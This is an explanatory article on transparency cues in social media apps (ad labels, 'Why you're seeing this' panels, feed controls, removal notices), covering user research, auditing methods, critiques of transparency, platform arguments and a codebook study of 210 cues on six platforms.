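# Transparency cues on algorithmic platforms: measuring what interfaces reveal about automated decisions and user control

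## What a transparency cue is

Social media platforms use automated systems to choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, and which content to remove or restrict. Small parts of the interface (labels, menu entries, buttons, notices) disclose that a system has made such a choice, give a reason for it, or let the person respond. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computer systems, call these parts transparency cues. They have begun to record where each cue appears, what the platform claims in it and what a person can do with it, so that they can compare services.

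### One phone screen

A typical social media feed might open with a post from an account the user does not follow, labelled "Suggested for you". The label marks the post as a recommendation, which a system picked from a large pool. The user learns little more than that the post did not come from a friend, and the label does not explain what in their past behaviour led to it. Some labels are more specific. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated June 2026) describes tags on recommended posts, such as "From Running". Tapping the tag opens related posts or the user's preferences, but the tag does not show how Instagram arrived at running.

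The next post has a "Sponsored" tag, an advertising cue that discloses that somebody paid for the placement but not why the ad reached this person. Facebook gives part of the explanation in a panel called "Why am I seeing this ad?", which dates from 2014. Sethuraman (2019), a product manager, wrote in the announcement *Why Am I Seeing This?* that the panel showed how basic demographic details, interests and website visits contributed to the choice. The company was then adding details about customer lists, which advertisers upload as emails or phone numbers and Facebook matches to profiles. The new details would include the date of the upload.

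The overflow menu in the corner of each post, which holds options that did not fit on the screen, includes the entry "Why you're seeing this". Facebook introduced its version for ordinary posts in 2019. According to Sethuraman's announcement, the panel shows the connection behind the post (a friend, a Group or a Page) and the information that "generally" has the most influence on the order of posts: how often the user interacts with posts from that person, Page or Group, how often they interact with that type of post, and the popularity of posts shared by the people, Pages and Groups they follow. The announcement mentions no way to see how much each factor counted for a particular post.

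A stated reason is a platform's own account of why an item appeared. TikTok put its stated reasons behind the share panel, under a question-mark icon. The reasons in TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) include the user's likes, comments and searches, the accounts they follow, and content that is recent or popular in their region. Some stated reasons are very loose. For example, "popular in your region" would fit many videos that the user never saw.

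The same menu has a "Not interested" button. This is a feed control, a button or setting that supposedly lets users change what the platform recommends or advertises to them. When our user presses it, the post vanishes, but the button comes with no text explaining whether the app will now avoid only that post, its author, or the whole subject, or for how long. On TikTok, according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’*, a user can tap "Details" after "Not Interested" and permanently filter out particular hashtags, which at least makes the scope and duration clear.

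A settings page deeper in the app lists the interests that the platform has inferred. Instagram's page, Your Algorithm, opens with an AI-generated summary of topics, and users can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Instagram mentions no way to trace a topic back to the taps or views that put it on the list. Facebook has a page of the same name, built from what each user does in the app, and has recently added a chatbot prompt where people can describe what they want in ordinary language. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports from Meta's engineering blog that when a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. This is useful to know before adding an interest, but few users are likely to look for it on an engineering blog.

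Last, the user finds a notice that the platform has removed one of their comments for breaking a rule, with a link to appeal. The notice concerns governance, the platform's enforcement of its own rules. It names the rule, but not which words broke it or whether a person or a program judged the comment. It is also the only element on this screen that lets the user dispute a decision the platform has already made, since the feed controls affect only what the user sees next.

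### Definition and borders

*Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) defines a transparency cue as an interface element that an ordinary user can see, that refers to the outcome of an automated decision by the platform, and that offers at least one of the following: a reason or source, a path to further information, or an action the user can take. Guo and Wei used this working definition to collect 210 cues from six platforms. The definition is deliberately broad. "Sponsored" qualifies because it names a source, and "Not interested" qualifies because it offers an action, even though it gives no explanation.

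Guo and Wei sort the decisions into three types. In recommendation and ranking, software called a recommender system estimates which items a person will want or respond to and selects or orders them accordingly. Advertising covers the targeting and delivery of paid content. Governance covers moderation and what platforms call integrity: removals, warnings about where content came from, and notices that explain an automated intervention.

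Profiling can be involved in any of these types. It is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about someone, such as their interests or likely behaviour, and European Union law imposes duties on those who do it. Recommender systems can use a lot of profiling or none. A feed that lists the newest posts from followed accounts doesn't need any. Instagram does profile its users, and one of its pages shows them the interests it has inferred.

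Several other things are called transparency but are not cues. A company transparency report describes the service as a whole. Meta publishes a quarterly report on what people see on Facebook, including the most widely distributed content, and offers its regulatory reports for download. Readers can learn a good deal about Facebook from these reports, but not why a particular post appeared on a particular phone. Meta's transparency site also has a searchable database of the ads now running on its services. The database is not a cue, but a link to it from an ad's menu would be part of one, because it would give the user something to check.

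A programmer can study a recommender system's published source code to see how the system combines its inputs, but to explain one person's feed they would also need that person's data, the pool of candidate posts and the numerical weights in use at that moment. Code is also written for specialists, and Guo and Wei exclude developer documentation from their definition.

Transparency cues are harder to distinguish from ordinary buttons. Guo and Wei leave out standard interface actions that have no algorithmic relevance, which excludes "Save" and "Copy link". Likes do affect ranking, but the "Like" button doesn't disclose this, and most people press it to please a friend. It seems best to treat the button as an input to the system rather than a cue. "Unfollow" is an ordinary button on a profile page, but Facebook also included it in its "Why am I seeing this post?" panel, where it is one of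 the actions the cue offers. Guo and Wei likewise take context into account for help pages, counting a documentation page when a user reaches it through a cue in the app.

### Three ways of gathering evidence

Most of what researchers know about cues comes from recording screens, from running sock-puppet accounts, or from asking and observing users.

A researcher can record cues by going through an app, taking a screenshot of each cue and noting every step on the way to it, as Guo and Wei did in the platforms' mobile apps. Software can do a similar job on the web. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) used a browser program to visit 2,400 websites every month for nine months and save their privacy policies and cookie-consent banners. Guo likens this to research on cues, which also treats visible interface elements as measurable signals of what a platform reveals. Anyone can go back and check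 the screenshots, but Guo and Wei acknowledge that a screenshot of an explanation cannot establish whether the explanation is accurate.

Sock-puppet accounts are scripted accounts that researchers run to observe how a platform responds. Suppose two new accounts watch the same videos for the same number of seconds, and only one of them presses "Not interested" on every cooking video. If cooking videos then become rarer in that account's feed than in the other's, the button probably had an effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues audited user agency on TikTok in this general way in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*. Scripts behave more regularly than people, so the effect may be larger or smaller in daily life.

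Neither approach can capture what people believe or want. To learn that, researchers run surveys, interviews and experiments, or watch people use a feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, combined surveys and interviews with tasks in which young adults curated a feed, because the preferences people state often differ from those their behaviour suggests. A questionnaire alone would have recorded only the stated preferences.

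Researchers need different methods to answer different questions about a "Not interested" button. They can use screenshots to check whether the button exists, how many taps it takes to reach and what text comes with it. They need scripted accounts to test whether it changes the feed. They have to ask users to find out whether they never noticed the button or mistook it for a way to report abuse.

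### Origins, and the idea of a folk theory

Explanations of automated suggestions are older than social media feeds. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl published a paper on explaining collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. A typical explanation is a single line under the suggestion, such as "people who liked this film also liked". Guo and Wei place their work in this tradition and take from it the idea that the form of an explanation should suit what the user is trying to do. Users of these early systems usually knew that they were getting recommendations, but many social media users did not.

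Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. To find out whether participants knew about News Feed filtering without revealing it to them, the researchers asked whether a public story that an imaginary friend had shared with all her friends would appear in their feed. They also asked participants why they thought they missed stories. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything, and thought they had missed stories by scrolling too fast or visiting too seldom. The researchers matched the sample to the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status, but it was small and local, and about half of the participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois, so the percentage is not a national estimate.

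The researchers' tool, FeedVis, then showed participants two columns side by side, one with every story from their friends over a week or less and the other with only the stories that had reached their feed. Some people were angry. Several had assumed that friends who were absent from their feed did not post. Others had drawn conclusions about their friendships. The woman whose remark gave the paper its title had taken a friend's absence as a sign that they were not close, and nothing on the screen had given her reason to suspect that the filter was responsible.

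Much of the anger faded as participants looked at what the filter had removed, which included many birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends. When asked to correct the feed, they changed the visibility level of 43% of their friends on average, but only 17% of the individual stories. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 21 had started to influence it by changing settings or by liking more or fewer posts.

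In the study, knowing about the filter had no visible connection with years on Facebook or number of friends, but it was connected with active use. Everyone who knew had tried at least one feed setting. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they attributed this to the statistics Facebook gave them on how many people each post had reached. Eslami and colleagues conclude that mere exposure to a filtered feed does not teach people that it is filtered. With 40 people and no experiment on this point, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since people who already suspect a filter may go looking for settings. The page managers are more persuasive evidence that cues inform people, because they could name the part of the interface that had alerted them. Ordinary users had less information available, since by Sethuraman's account Facebook first built information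 about ranking into the app itself in 2019.

Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray presented a related study at the same 2015 conference. In an open-ended survey question, they asked Facebook users whether they believed their News Feed showed them every post their friends created. The answers contained a wide range of beliefs about what was happening and why. Rader and Gray also pointed out that the system takes people's behaviour as input and people act on what they believe about the system, so a widespread belief, true or false, can change what the system does.

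Such beliefs are known as folk theories, which are users' informal accounts of how a feed works, based on experience, hearsay and whatever the interface reveals. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a 2016 study that also drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users, identified ten folk theories. It also tested an interface with "seams", visible hints of how the automation worked, which are similar to transparency cues.

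People act on these theories. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial words higher. They also cite users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because other people kept liking them. One participant in their own study avoided interacting with certain friends to keep those friends' posts out of the feed.

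Sparse cues leave room for users to form wrong theories about why a post appeared. "Suggested for you" is compatible with almost any explanation, such as something the user searched for, a friend's taste, or a microphone that listens in. Experience doesn't reliably settle the question either, because a person who likes a friend's photo and later sees more of that friend can't tell whether the like was the cause or the friend just posted more that week. A more specific cue would rule out some explanations if it were accurate, but an inaccurate one would lend the platform's authority to another wrong theory.

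Users who know more about algorithms are not always more active. In the 2015 study, people who learned that their feeds were filtered took more control of them. *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of young American adults ten years later, found that those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles but were less likely to correct misinformation or engage with opposing views. Both results can be true, because adjusting one's own feed takes much less effort than arguing with strangers, and the survey found only a correlation between knowledge and withdrawal. It suggests that knowing how a feed works may make some people cynical, particularly those who feel they can do little about it.

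## The main views of what a visible cue can show

Suppose TikTok recommends a cooking video and gives the reason "You commented on similar videos". One researcher might record where that line appears and how many taps it took to find. Another might check whether the account ever commented on anything, or ask users how they interpret the explanation. Critics doubt that such explanations give users much power over TikTok, while platform operators argue that a short reason is what users need and about as much as anyone can truthfully give.

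### Recording the interface

Guo and Wei recorded cues by screenshot. The main practical argument for this method is that anybody with a phone can inspect a cue. The researcher needs no data from the company and can follow the same procedure on Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. Guo and Wei kept a log of ambiguous cases so they could decide similar ones in the same way.

The approach also rests on the argument that, for most users, a platform's transparency consists of what they come across while scrolling, because few read its policy pages and fewer read its engineering papers. An explanation six taps away might meet a legal requirement, but someone who wonders briefly about a post is unlikely to see it. Guo and Wei call it "compliance by displacement" when a platform technically provides an explanation but puts it where few users will go. They measure this by interaction depth, the number of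 actions needed to reach the first explanation, disclosure or control.

Recording an interface's visible cues works best when a cue is missing. If a removal notice has no appeal link, the recording is enough to establish, without a scripted account, that the user can't appeal from that notice. A link is weaker evidence that the user can appeal, because it might lead to a form that nobody reads.

Since interfaces differ between devices, regions and accounts, Guo and Wei note the context of each screenshot. They describe their counts as "structured interface snapshots" and do not offer them as stable estimates of how common each kind of cue is. They propose repeating the exercise over time to see whether platforms move explanations closer to or further from the posts they explain.

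### Testing the system behind the cue

Auditing researchers object that a platform can write anything it likes in a panel. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) recommend tests with simulated users, which they call algorithmic auditing. They contrast this with conventional auditing, which grew out of financial reporting and in which an auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the visit. That suits an approval procedure, which will probably work the same way tomorrow, but a recommender system keeps changing as people use it. They also point out that judging a platform by its own explanations is circular, because the audit needs to check whether those explanations are accurate.

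It is much easier for an auditor to show that a stated reason is false than to show that it is the main reason for a recommendation. An auditor can refute TikTok's "You commented on similar videos" if it appears on an account that has never commented. If the account did comment, the comments may still not explain the recommendation, because TikTok might have recommended the video anyway. To find out, the auditor needs two accounts that differ only in their comments. Even if the comments had an effect, it could be tiny compared with the effect of watch time, which the cue doesn't mention.

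Feed controls are simpler to test because they are supposed to change the feed. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method they call cloning, in which they copy one account's viewing history to several others. They then use each account differently, for example by marking videos on a topic as "Not interested" on one and skipping them on another. The skipping account serves as a baseline, since a button that works no better than scrolling past is of little use to the user.

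An auditor would want to repeat such a comparison on several accounts before believing the result. Solarova and colleagues list difficulties from an earlier auditing guide, including noise from personalisation and the choice of a baseline. They also warn that small decisions, such as how long each session lasts, can change an audit's conclusions. If a test shows no effect, the button may do nothing, or the scripted account may not have pressed it often enough.

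### Starting from the user

Researchers who run experiments and surveys treat a cue as a message, which does no good if nobody notices it, however accurate it is. They would show the cue to a random half of their participants, withhold it from the rest, and compare what the two groups understand and do. A demanding version would ask people to predict what will happen after they press a button. This is better than asking whether they feel informed, because a false explanation can also make people feel informed. Guo and Wei similarly warn that users' satisfaction with a personalised explanation does not show that they could check it.

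Researchers evaluating an explanation first have to decide what counts as success. In a 2007 survey of explanations in recommender systems, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff distinguished seven aims: showing how the system works, letting users tell it that it is wrong, increasing their trust, helping them decide well, helping them decide quickly, persuading them to try something, and making the system pleasant to use. These aims can conflict. For example, "People like you loved this film" may persuade someone to watch a film they end up disliking, and so fail to help them decide well.

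In a 2016 experiment, René Kizilcec tested how the amount of information in an interface affects people's trust in an algorithm, a question platforms have an interest in answering. But trust is a particularly awkward measure because more of it is an improvement only if the system deserves it. If a cue made people trust a feed that ignored their choices, an experimenter who measured only trust would record a benefit.

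User research is useful to auditors too. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that an audit may find a change after someone uses a control, but that the change may still fall short of what the person expected. For example, a man who presses "Not interested" because dieting videos upset him probably wants them gone, and may not be satisfied with seeing a third fewer. Solarova and colleagues describe "sociotechnical audits", a design by Lam and colleagues that adds large-scale user studies to tests of inputs and outputs, partly because some harms only emerge from what people see and do over time.

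### Seeing is not the same as holding to account

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) give ten ways in which an assumption behind much of this work can fail. People who call for transparency often reason that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it, and that its owners will then have to answer for what it does. Ananny and Crawford trace this reasoning to the Enlightenment, through press-freedom laws and Jeremy Bentham's belief that people behave better under strict watch.

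Some of transparency's failures have to do with power. Exposure works through shame, so it does little to a company that can tolerate bad publicity, and it changes nothing if no institution is ready to act on what is revealed. If misconduct continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical. Transparency also leaves each person to find and interpret the information, like an ideal shopper comparing products that are all equally open to inspection. This is hard for someone who has scrolled past forty "Sponsored" labels in an evening.

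Openness can also cause harm or be used to conceal information. Full disclosure may expose vulnerable people to intimidation, and companies similarly argue that it would reveal trade secrets and let people game their systems. An organisation can hide a document by releasing too many others, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Professionals may make a show of openness while guarding their expertise. Ananny and Crawford add that openness does not necessarily create trust, and that framing the choice as total secrecy or total disclosure obscures the question of what kind of accountability people want.

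Ananny and Crawford's remaining objections are about whether seeing a system lets people understand it. They draw on a tradition in education in which children learn how complex things work by experimenting with the parts. Even engineers can't always explain why a system they built behaves as it does. Systems also change, so the complete code and training data would describe a learning system only as it was at one moment.

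If they are right, a "Why you're seeing this" panel could be accurate, easy to reach and clear without giving the user any more control. Suppose the panel shows that Facebook used someone's location, and they object. Unless they find a setting to change, they can only accept it or leave Facebook. An appeal link gives them more control if someone has to reconsider the decision.

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the code together with the people, rules and institutions around it. They do not want less transparency, but they call looking inside a system "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient". They also ask what a system should be accountable for, and to whom. To persuade them that a cue had contributed to accountability, a researcher would have to trace its consequences, for instance by showing that an ad label led to a journalist's investigation and then to a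 change in the platform's rules.

Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. This suggests that a link to a public ad archive could matter even if ordinary users never open it, as long as reporters do. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023) focuses on the people who write explanations for these audiences. It treats the limits that Ananny and Crawford identified as opportunities, and recommends explanations that are relevant and useful to different publics.

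### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity that people tend to lump together as the "black box". The first is secrecy, when a company conceals how its system works to protect itself or its competitive position. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people can't read code. The third is inherent in machine learning, where a program derives its rules from examples. Those rules can involve a great many variables and need not resemble human reasoning.

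Burrell's example is a spam filter. A person recognises a scam by its genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of the country. The filter ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word, which it learned from earlier emails. Anyone can print out the weights, but the list won't resemble the reason a person would give for distrusting the letter.

The distinction matters because the obstacles need different remedies. A law can force a company to reveal a secret, and clear writing can help people who don't read code, but neither will explain a model's weights as reasons a person can understand. The distinction also makes companies' excuses easier to examine, since the difficulty of understanding a learned model does not explain why a company would refuse to let outsiders test it.

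All three obstacles apply to X. Elon Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to publish the code that decides which posts and ads the service recommends within seven days, PPC Land reported, and X released code that month. xAI says in its documentation that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and a weighted combination of these predictions gives the post's final score.

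Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, argued that the published code of X's algorithm reveals less than one might think. He said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that readers could find a preference for Musk's posts directly in the code of earlier versions, whereas biases now come from what the model learned about which posts attract attention. The article adds that the release lacked information about the training data and did not appear to include the weights. The missing material is secret, only programmers can use the published code, and the trained model would be hard to interpret even if X published all of it.

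### The platforms' case

Companies defend short explanations and simple buttons partly on practical grounds. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Meta put explanations inside its apps because not everyone finds the information it publishes on a website. He also rejected the idea that algorithms leave people powerless and listed the controls they could use.

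More detail may not help people. Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) announced public pages that each explain one ranking or recommendation system to readers without technical training. Meta wrote that it had learned that too much technical detail can obscure how a system works, so each card presents only the ten most important prediction models. Each card also explains how people can customise what they see, because they had asked for more control. This approach is sensible, but the announcement contains no figures from Meta's research, so outsiders can't judge how much detail is too much.

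The companies also argue that no short explanation of a large model could be complete. Meta says Facebook's feed ranking draws on thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models, and that the combination matters more than any one of them. The importance of each prediction depends on the person and the post. Expected viewing time may be the best guide for a video, while the chance of a click may be better for a link to an article. In a 2021 post about its recommendation system, YouTube said the system uses over 80 billion signals and has no set formula. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate poorly, YouTube gives their shares little weight. A single ranked list of factors would therefore be wrong for many users.

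A simplified example shows why this is more than an excuse. Suppose a platform scores each post as follows:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will take that action, and each w is the weight the platform gives it. The formula is short, but every probability comes from a model with many inputs, and the inputs interact. Suppose the model predicts a like with probability 0.6 for people who both watch cooking videos and open the app in the evening, and 0.1 for everyone else. Removing either fact lowers the prediction to 0.1, so each seems to account for the entire difference of 0.5. The explanation "You watch cooking videos" is then true, but it omits a condition that mattered just as much. Any division of the credit between the two depends on a convention, and when a model has thousands of inputs, a short explanation can include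 only some of them.

Finally, the companies say that disclosing details helps spammers and others get around their rules. Clegg wrote that Meta can safely disclose only so much about the signals it uses to identify harmful content. *Meta's new 'system cards' make Instagram's AI algorithm a little less mysterious*, in Popular Science, also quotes the company's warning that malicious actors could use the information in some cards to reverse-engineer a system.

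In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the claim that recommendation algorithms are too complicated to explain. He argues that it is fairly easy to understand what engineers train them to do and which inputs they use. He considers companies' secrecy about the details a serious but separate problem. People understand how cars work even though much of the engineering is proprietary. By his account, YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects the user to watch them. YouTube could therefore truthfully say, in one short sentence under a video, that it expected the viewer to keep watching. This would explain the purpose of the recommendation, though not the whole calculation.

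The argument from complexity seems right that a cue cannot give a complete explanation, but it does not justify giving a false reason. The argument about spammers applies to only some signals. Meta publishes categories covering most of its ranking signals and says it withholds detail about the subset that identifies problematic content. It is hard to see how a spammer would benefit if Facebook told a user which of their own clicks had led to a cooking video.

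### Where the views part

These views are largely compatible. Auditors need to know which cues a service has before they can decide what to test, and researchers who record interfaces can tell them. Experimenters need the auditors' results, because helping people understand a false explanation has no benefit. Clegg's reason for putting explanations inside the app is close to Guo and Wei's reason for counting taps. If people learn about a system by experimenting with it, as Ananny and Crawford suggest, they would benefit from controls with visible effects.

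Disagreements start when people use cues to judge a platform. A comparison between two services may be unfair even if researchers follow the same procedure on both. One service may have more cues because it makes more kinds of recommendations, or because the researcher's account was part of a company experiment. Popular Science quotes Meta conceding that a system card may not be equally relevant to everyone because the company keeps testing new versions. An auditor would add that five accurate cues may be more useful than twenty doubtful ones.

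People also disagree about what makes a stated reason true. A platform may think it enough to name one contributing factor. An auditor would want to know whether the video would have appeared without that factor. Someone persuaded by Burrell might doubt that any sentence about a single user action can represent what a learned model did. If so, the platform should perhaps describe the system's goal instead, as Narayanan does.

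People disagree about how much effect a user control must have and how long that effect must last. Meta states that "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and of similar content. This would be true even if the reduction were slight and lasted only a week, but it would disappoint anyone who expected the subject to disappear.

The benefit to users is harder to settle because it depends on which benefit is meant. A cue might make the feed more pleasant, correct a mistaken belief, reduce unwanted posts or help someone challenge a decision. A reassuring explanation could make the feed more pleasant but also make people less inclined to question the platform. Companies mostly write about relevance and customisation, while Ananny and Crawford care about who has the power to change the system, so they could accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether the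 cue succeeded.

These views have different implications for law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to be open about their recommender systems and the largest ones to undergo independent audits every year. If accessibility is the main problem, legislators could specify where an explanation must appear and the maximum number of taps needed to reach it. If accuracy is the problem, regulators need people who can test the system's behaviour, as Solarova and colleagues recommend. But if Ananny and Crawford are right, neither measure will achieve much unless someone has the authority and the will to make a platform change what the tests uncover.

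## How cues are coded, and what 210 of them on six platforms showed

Guo and Wei propose a codebook, a set of written categories for turning screenshots into data that researchers can compare. It includes a method for counting the taps between a post and its explanation. A law that capped the number of taps would need an agreed method of counting them. Guo and Wei applied the codebook to the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and posted the results in February 2026.

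### From screen to record

Some cues were visible in the feed, but the two researchers had to open menus, settings and help pages to find others. With each screenshot they recorded a navigation path, the steps leading to the cue. The path is necessary because a screenshot of a settings page looks the same whether the user reached it in two taps or seven.

Each recorded occurrence is a cue instance, and instances with the same wording and steps form one cue type. For example, an identical "Sponsored" label on ads in a platform's main feed, stories and video tab counts as three instances of one type. Guo and Wei treated platform-specific variants as separate types. They recorded 210 instances of 74 types, an average of a little under three instances per type. They calculate percentages from instances, so a label that appears in many places counts for more than a rare one.

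Researchers who walk through an app see only what their own accounts receive. This is one reason to ask users for screenshots of their feeds, as Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) did in *Exploring social media users’ experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*. The limitation is most serious for governance cues, because an account that never breaks a rule may never get a removal notice. Guo and Wei acknowledge that governance cues are hard to observe. They found 29, on five of the six platforms, compared with 114 cues for recommendation and ranking and 67 for advertising.

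### The codebook

The attributes fall under three headings: design form, information content and user agency.

Design form describes where a cue appears and how many interactions it takes to reach it. A cue can be a label beside the item, or it can appear in an overflow menu or information panel, on a settings page or dashboard, or in a documentation or policy portal. A label beside the item is co-present and has an interaction depth of zero. For all other cues, the coder counts interactions from the feed or, for an intervention, from the notice.

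The count stops at the first explanation, disclosure or control, so it can understate the work a task takes. According to Meta's *Can you block or hide ads showing on your Facebook account*, to stop seeing an advertiser's ads on Facebook, a user opens the ad's options, selects "Why am I seeing this ad?" and looks there for the option to hide the advertiser. The explanation is at depth two, but to hide the advertiser the user has to tap at least once more and then follow on-screen instructions.

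The coder classifies each cue's information content, meaning what it tells the user. Provenance or disclosure cues, such as "Sponsored", identify a source or reveal that a decision was made. Reason-giving cues, such as "Because you follow Anna", connect the item to something about the user or other people. Mechanism-level cues describe how the system works, for example that it ranks posts by how likely people are to comment.

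The coder also notes whether the cue has a traceability hook, a link to something the user can check, such as an activity history or log. A separate count covers links to public repositories such as ad libraries.

User agency is what a cue lets the person do. Many cues allow no direct action. Some allow a content-level action, such as hiding a post or asking to see less like it, and others allow a preference-level action, such as editing a list of interests. A cue is contestable if it includes an explicit way to report something or to appeal.

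The last attribute is the consequence statement, which is text about how widely a control applies or how long its effect lasts. For example, TikTok (2023) says that muting an advertiser stops that advertiser from reaching the user for 28 days, which covers both scope and duration. However, this description would count as a consequence statement only if it appeared in the app as well as in an announcement.

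### One cue, coded in full

Suppose a video app recommends a clip about bread. The user taps the three dots beside it and then "Why you're seeing this". A panel opens with only the line "Because you watched similar videos" and a "See less" button. A coder would fill in the record as follows.

| Attribute | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision type | Recommendation and ranking | The panel concerns a suggested video |
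| Surface | Overflow menu or information panel | The user opens it from the three dots |
| Interaction depth | 2 | One tap for the menu, one for the panel |
| Co-present | No | The video shows no explanation beside it |
| Information | Reason-giving | The line refers to the user's past viewing |
| Traceability hook | No | The panel has no link to the watch history |
| Public repository | No | The panel has no link to one |
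| Action | Content-level | "See less" responds to this kind of video |
| Consequence statement | No | No text explains what "See less" will change |
| Contestability | No | The panel has no report or appeal link |

Small changes to the design would alter the record. A link to the list of videos the user had watched would give the panel a traceability hook. Adding the sentence "We'll show you fewer baking videos for 30 days" would provide a consequence statement, and moving the line under the caption would make the cue co-present. However, the record would be the same if the platform had invented the reason.

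The case is less clear if the "See less" button is in the menu, above "Why you're seeing this". The user then reaches a control after one tap and a reason after two. A coder could record one cue at depth one or two cues at different depths, and the choice would affect the totals. Guo and Wei's log of ambiguous cases helps coders choose consistently, which matters more than which option they choose.

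### Where the cues were

Almost half of the cues were in menus or panels, and fewer than one in five were visible beside the item they concerned.

| Surface | Instances | Share | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label beside the item | 38 | 18% | 0 |
| Overflow menu or information panel | 103 | 49% | 2 |
| Settings page or dashboard | 50 | 24% | 4 |
| Documentation or policy portal | 19 | 9% | 5 |

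The median for all 210 cues is two steps, but this figure mostly describes the menus, so the separate medians are more informative. When the cues are ordered by depth, the 38 co-present cues come first and the menu cues take up most of the middle. If the platforms moved every settings page ten taps deeper, the overall median would probably still be two.

Guo and Wei report that 82% of cues require the user to leave the decision surface, the place where the result of the decision appears. "Leave" is too strong for some of these cues, because in many apps a menu slides up over the lower part of the screen while the post stays visible above it. *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy and safety settings, counted such menus separately from full changes of screen. If Guo and Wei had done the same, some of their 103 menu cues might have seemed much closer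 to the post than a help page does.

The 18% is also a share of the cues in the collection, so it is a poor guide to how often people see them. A "Sponsored" label appears on every ad, so someone may see it constantly without ever opening a documentation portal. The 18% isn't the share of posts that carry a visible cue either, because posts without cues aren't counted. If the platforms deleted all their settings pages and documentation, the co-present share would rise from 18% to 27%, even though the feed would look the same.

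### What a tap count leaves out

Interaction depth describes the steps a user takes to reach a control when they already know where it is. Dong and colleagues measured how many more steps a user can need when they don't know. They recorded the minimum number of clicks from the home screen for six tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. They defined a click as a tap that makes the interface respond, and counted scrolling separately. Eleven teenagers aged 14 to 17 then each tried the tasks on two platforms while describing what they were looking for.

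Most of the tasks involved settings, but one was reporting a post, which Guo and Wei's codebook treats as a form of contestability. Reporting on YouTube takes at least four clicks, and the four teenagers who tried it needed 9.5 on average. On Snapchat the minimum is five, and three teenagers took between 5 and 24. Snapchat and TikTok let people report a post by pressing and holding it, but nothing on the screen indicates this. One participant stopped looking for TikTok's report option and got further only after the researcher suggested a long press. Guo and Wei would count such an option as one or two steps away.

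Deleting a TikTok account takes at least five clicks, and all seven teenagers who tried it used between 9 and 12. Dong and colleagues interpret a narrow range like this as effort that the platform imposes on every user, and a wide range, as on Snapchat, as a sign that some people recognised the route and others did not. The groups were tiny, and each attempt began wherever the previous task had ended, so the comparison with the minimum is only rough.

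Few clicks don't always mean that a task was easy. The researchers needed 83 to adjust all of Instagram's notification settings, whereas the teenagers averaged 4.6 because they kept the defaults, paused notifications or changed only a few categories. Guo and Wei's depth is therefore best read as the least effort a cue can require. It is useful for comparing routes, but someone who doesn't know what the three dots are for may not find a cue even at a depth of two.

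### What the cues offered

Guo and Wei classed 46% of the cues as mainly provenance or disclosure, 41% as reason-giving and 13% as descriptions of a mechanism. Platforms thus gave reasons about as often as they attached bare labels, but they rarely gave users a way to check those reasons. Only 29 cues (14%) had a traceability hook, and 12 or 13 linked to a public repository. Even with a link to the watch history, our user could catch a plainly false reason but not confirm a true one.

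Of the cues, 55% allowed no direct action, 29% let the user act on a piece of content, 11% let them change a preference, and 5% let them contest something. About 19 of the 38 co-present cues were also actionable.

Nineteen of the 210 cues (9%) explained the scope or duration of a consequence. Among cues that offered an action, 86% had no such explanation, so about a dozen did. The rest of the 19 must be cues without an action, perhaps notices that tell someone how long a restriction will last. Guo and Wei worry that pressing a button whose consequences are unexplained may become a ritual.

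### Recommendations, advertising and governance

The totals conceal large differences between the types of decision.

| Decision type | Instances | Types | Co-present | Traceability hook | Contestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 41 | 10 (9%) | 8 (7%) | 2 (2%) |
| Advertising | 67 | 23 | 24 (36%) | 17 (25%) | 0 (0%) |
| Governance | 29 | 10 | 4 (14%) | 4 (14%) | 9 (31%) |
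| All | 210 | 74 | 38 (18%) | 29 (14%) | 11 (5%) |

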